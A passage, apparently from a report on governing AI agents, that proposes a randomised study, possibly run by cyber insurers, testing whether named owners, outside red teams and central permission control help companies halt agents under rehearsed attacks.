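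The insurer should choose among these measures by weighing the effort and expense of each, as well as the strength of its evidence. Naming an owner for the claims agent takes a few meetings, and the insurer can change the name later, so weak evidence is enough to justify it. A dedicated head of AI security costs a salary every year. With one important agent to protect, the insurer would probably get more from spending that money on testing and on engineers' time to fix what the testers find.

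### A study that could decide between them

Settling these questions by counting breaches would require data from many companies. If 20% of companies have an AI incident each year and a better structure would cut that to 15%, a study would need about 900 companies in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Rehearsed attacks need far fewer. Suppose testers send a company's agent a set of harmless hostile messages, and 40% of companies halt the agent within ten minutes. If a better structure raised that to 60%, about 95 companies in each group would be enough. A study of 200 mid-sized companies with agents that can pay, write to customers or change records could therefore test two claims at once, by drawing lots twice:

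1. Half of the companies name one accountable owner in writing, with the power to stop the agent. The other half keep their present arrangements for a year.
2. In a separate draw, half get an outside red team, while the others have their own engineers test the agent for the same number of days.

Every company counts in both comparisons, so each comparison has 100 companies on either side. After six and twelve months, assessors who do not know which group a company belongs to would attack all 200 agents with messages none of the companies have seen. They would record how many attacks worked, how long each company took to halt its agent, and how many known flaws remained open. They could also plant an unapproved permission and record how long the company took to discover it. Two days of assessment per company in each round, at an assumed $2,000 a day, would cost a total of $1.6 million.

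The other two claims are harder to test by random assignment, because few companies would let a researcher decide whether they hire an executive. To test central control, a large company could require central approval of AI permissions in a randomly chosen half of its business units, then extend the requirement to the rest a year later. To test the effect of a dedicated head of AI security, researchers could compare companies that fill the post this year with similar companies that plan to fill it next year. They would need to follow both groups for several years, in case a new head, like a new board committee, uncovers old problems first.

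Cyber insurers are well placed to run such a study because they already see losses across many customers and could offer lower premiums to those that take part. They could also ask every applicant who is accountable for each AI agent, and later compare the answers with claims. Hinton warns that an application form captures only what the applicant knows and declares, so insurers should ask for the responsibility matrix itself and phone a few of the people named in it.

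Volunteers for the study would probably be more careful than the average company, and rehearsed attacks are milder than real ones. Some companies in the comparison group would name an owner partway through, which would make the difference between the groups look smaller than it is. The researchers should therefore publish in advance which results they will treat as a success. If companies with a named owner halted their agents no faster than the others, it would be better for the insurer to discuss alarm rules at its next meeting than the matrix.
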